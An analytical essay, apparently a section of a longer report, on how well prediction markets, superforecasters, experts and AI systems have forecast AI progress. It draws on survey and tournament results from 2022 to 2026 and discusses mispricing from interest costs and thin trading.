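Suppose a contract pays $1 in seven years if an event happens, and a trader thinks the chance is 50%. The expected payout is 50 cents, but 38 cents in a savings account at 4% interest would also grow to 50 cents in seven years (0.38 × 1.04⁷ ≈ 0.50). The trader therefore has no reason to pay more than 38 cents for the contract, and anyone who reads that price as a 38% chance will underestimate the probability the trader has in mind.

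Interest can also make a price too high. Suppose the event is very unlikely but Yes costs 15 cents. Betting against it means buying No for 85 cents, which returns at most $1 after seven years, while 85 cents in savings would grow to $1.12. Even someone certain that the event wouldn't happen would earn more from savings. The same is true at any Yes price below 24 cents, so an unlikely event can stay overpriced for years.

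In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on an announcement before 2030 had less than four years to run, with Yes at 44 cents and No at 56 cents. If the stake earned nothing, buying Yes would have beaten a 4% savings account only for people who put the chance above 51%, and buying No only for people who put it below 35%. Everyone in between would have done better to stay out, so the price is weak evidence of where in that range the true chance lies. The problem disappears if the exchange pays the same interest on the stake as the savings account. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, which should make its long-dated prices more reliable than this calculation suggests.

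### Thin trading

The interest traders forgo hardly matters for a contract that ends within months, but low volume still does. By mid-June, Polymarket's contract had drawn 504 traders and $78,000 in total volume. The 25 most recent entries in Struct's trading record covered about six days and totaled less than $300. By comparison, bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in a single week of late 2025.

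The usual defence of prediction markets, that traders profit by correcting wrong prices, is convincing for a busy market but less so for a small one. In June, a trader certain that OpenAI would make no announcement could have bought No at 88 cents and earned about 14% by the end of the year. But Struct put the money available for trading at about $9,000, so the profit would have been around $1,200 at most, too little for most professional traders to research the future of AI.

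## How earlier forecasts turned out, and whether superforecasters or experts did better

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival yet, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI have reached their target dates, and most were too low. Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve, though the experts were usually somewhat closer.

### The AI Digest survey on 2025

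At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a group that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, asked people to forecast where AI would stand a year later. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025), 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

AI Digest found most of the survey's respondents through X and its own newsletter, so they weren't a cross-section of experts. Epoch AI, which scored the survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This group was probably more likely than any other to overestimate AI progress in 2025.

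| Question | Value at time of survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
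| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents forecast most of the benchmark results well. Their least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, partly because some of them thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

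The FrontierMath forecast looks nearly perfect, but it pools two wrong answers. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. That was already above what the median respondent before the announcement had expected for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. Epoch AI found that the median before the announcement was about 30 points too low and the median after it about 10 points too high. The overall median came out at 40% because of how many people happened to answer on each side of the announcement. (The 24% was also OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI's tests of o3 gave about 19%, and the final 40.7% comes from Epoch AI, so the later respondents started from a flattering figure.)

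Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline was out of date because its OpenAI component dated from August 2024. With year-end figures, it would have been about $6.4 billion. The outdated baseline explains only part of the error. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, which from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

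Between a third and two-fifths of those answering each question also gave an 80% interval. These intervals contained the true value 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. Across all seven questions the figure was about 77%, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. But the 906 intervals cover only seven outcomes, and a single surprising outcome, such as revenue, can make many of them miss at once.

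AI Digest also asked about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were, which ran from low to critical in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, in April 2025. The ratings in the other three all rose. The median respondent had given a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy, which includes the ability to resist being shut down. The Brier score for these medians is

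[(0.60 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²] ÷ 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% every time. But three questions can't show that the respondents lacked skill. If the weapons median had been 32% instead of 30%, the score would have been just under 0.25. The questions were also linked, since one company assigned all three ratings, and a single powerful model could have raised them together. The weapons forecast was still a real miss. Many respondents doubted that AI would give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 did.

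People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but neither camp scored clearly better. The short-timeline camp averaged −0.01 on the benchmark questions and the long-timeline camp 0.06, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). Individual forecasters' scores ran from about −6 to 2. Even a clear difference in accuracy might not have been much evidence about when AGI will arrive. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters.

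AI Digest has since opened a follow-up survey on 2026, which it can't score until the year is over.

### The 2022 tournament

The AI Digest results don't separate superforecasters from experts. The best evidence for comparing the two groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts, made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

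Over those 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

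On AI they weren't equal. The table shows the probability each group had put on what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
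| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but were still badly surprised. On the olympiad, the squared errors were 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The four outcomes aren't independent. They all depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone who underestimated that in 2022 was likely to miss all four.

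On the climate questions, by contrast, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice as high as the superforecasters'. In both fields the superforecasters expected slower technological progress than the experts did, which made them less wrong about hydrogen and more wrong about AI. This suggests that, despite the overall tie, the superforecasters were generally more cautious, which helped their accuracy on some technologies and hurt it on others.

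Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly, which favours such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing one group over the other would have.

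The institute also compared people's accuracy on short-range questions with their views of the long-range risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. This makes it harder to settle arguments about distant events by looking at who forecast the last few years best. More tournament questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

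### Todd's tally of more recent forecasts

The tournament forecasts were made before ChatGPT, and both groups have had plenty of time to learn since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of more recent progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

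The LEAP figures bear out the claim that forecasts were too low:

- On FrontierMath, Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert expected AI to reach 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public 50%. Todd puts the actual score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and 53% would mean eight.
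- On revenue, Todd says superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They had already passed that by August, when the total was $105 billion, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026).

The evidence that experts did better than superforecasters is weaker. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than experts in LEAP's first three waves, a much smaller gap than in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute reported from Wave 8 that, by spring 2026, superforecasters' forecasts for the length of software tasks AI could complete were higher than experts'. If superforecasters were more cautious in 2025, they seem to have corrected for it faster than the experts.

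Todd also chose which questions to count, and isn't a neutral judge. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and a few months earlier had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That argument looks stronger if other people's forecasts were too slow. But the tally includes several of Todd's own misses. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which AI passed a year early, and Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may have been too high. The tally also shows that most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

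Todd's explanation for the misses is plausible. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which continued. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When ability improves at a steady rate, a score may take about as long to go from 10% to 20% as it took to go from 2% to 4%, so a forecast that adds only two points to 10% will be far too low.

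A fairer comparison would score every panelist on every LEAP question that has come due, including the less interesting ones. The institute has said it wants to identify the most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics.

### The miss on mathematics

The clearest failure concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one when LEAP asked about them in August and September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluid flow. Todd notes that formal validation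 could take several years.

Superforecasters, the public and every type of expert gave similar answers, so no group did better than the others. Individuals disagreed more than the groups did. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Panelists with high forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems and might need a year or a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. An AI solution did appear about 20 months after his statement, but it came from OpenAI. Panelists with low forecasts tended to dismiss such company statements. They argued that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career and may need new concepts. Many also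 noted that only one Millennium problem had been solved in 25 years.

Some of the forecasts were low partly because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Many panelists thought this delay ruled out 2027, and perhaps 2030, whatever AI could do. That may have lowered the median, but it can't explain why the median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would still have made no such contribution by 2040.

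AI researchers surveyed a little earlier were much further off. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences, according to its *FAQ*. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need 27 more years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, which meant about 2050. In December 2024, the median was about 2054 by Todd's reading of the results, nearly three decades later than OpenAI's solution.

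Todd did no better, putting the chance at 7% by December 2027. Todd had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known solutions, as on FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas.

### AI against the superforecasters

LEAP's three groups also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, and their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2033. In early 2026, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the best AI on "market questions", which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets.

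By July the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and ranked above their median forecast on market questions. If the two were equally accurate, an overall gap this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The differences between the superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind could also be due to chance. LEAP's question was about AI *beating* superforecasters, so parity doesn't settle it, but all three medians now look too late.

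Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024. It adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although they normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute compares the two groups using a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which it admits grows less reliable with time. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

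Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the market prices that ForecastBench supplies with its market questions. Forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench clearly beat the supplied price. The analysis used a stricter test because, with that many forecasters, a few would seem to beat the price by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A program that repeated the price would therefore have been among the best forecasters, so the market questions are a poor test of independent judgment for both people and machines.

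The objection about old human forecasts doesn't apply to Metaculus's contests, in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment itself praised the contests for this and noted that the professionals had led by a large margin. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every AI system.

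These contests mostly use questions that resolve within months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to other kinds, such as questions about what would happen if some event occurred.
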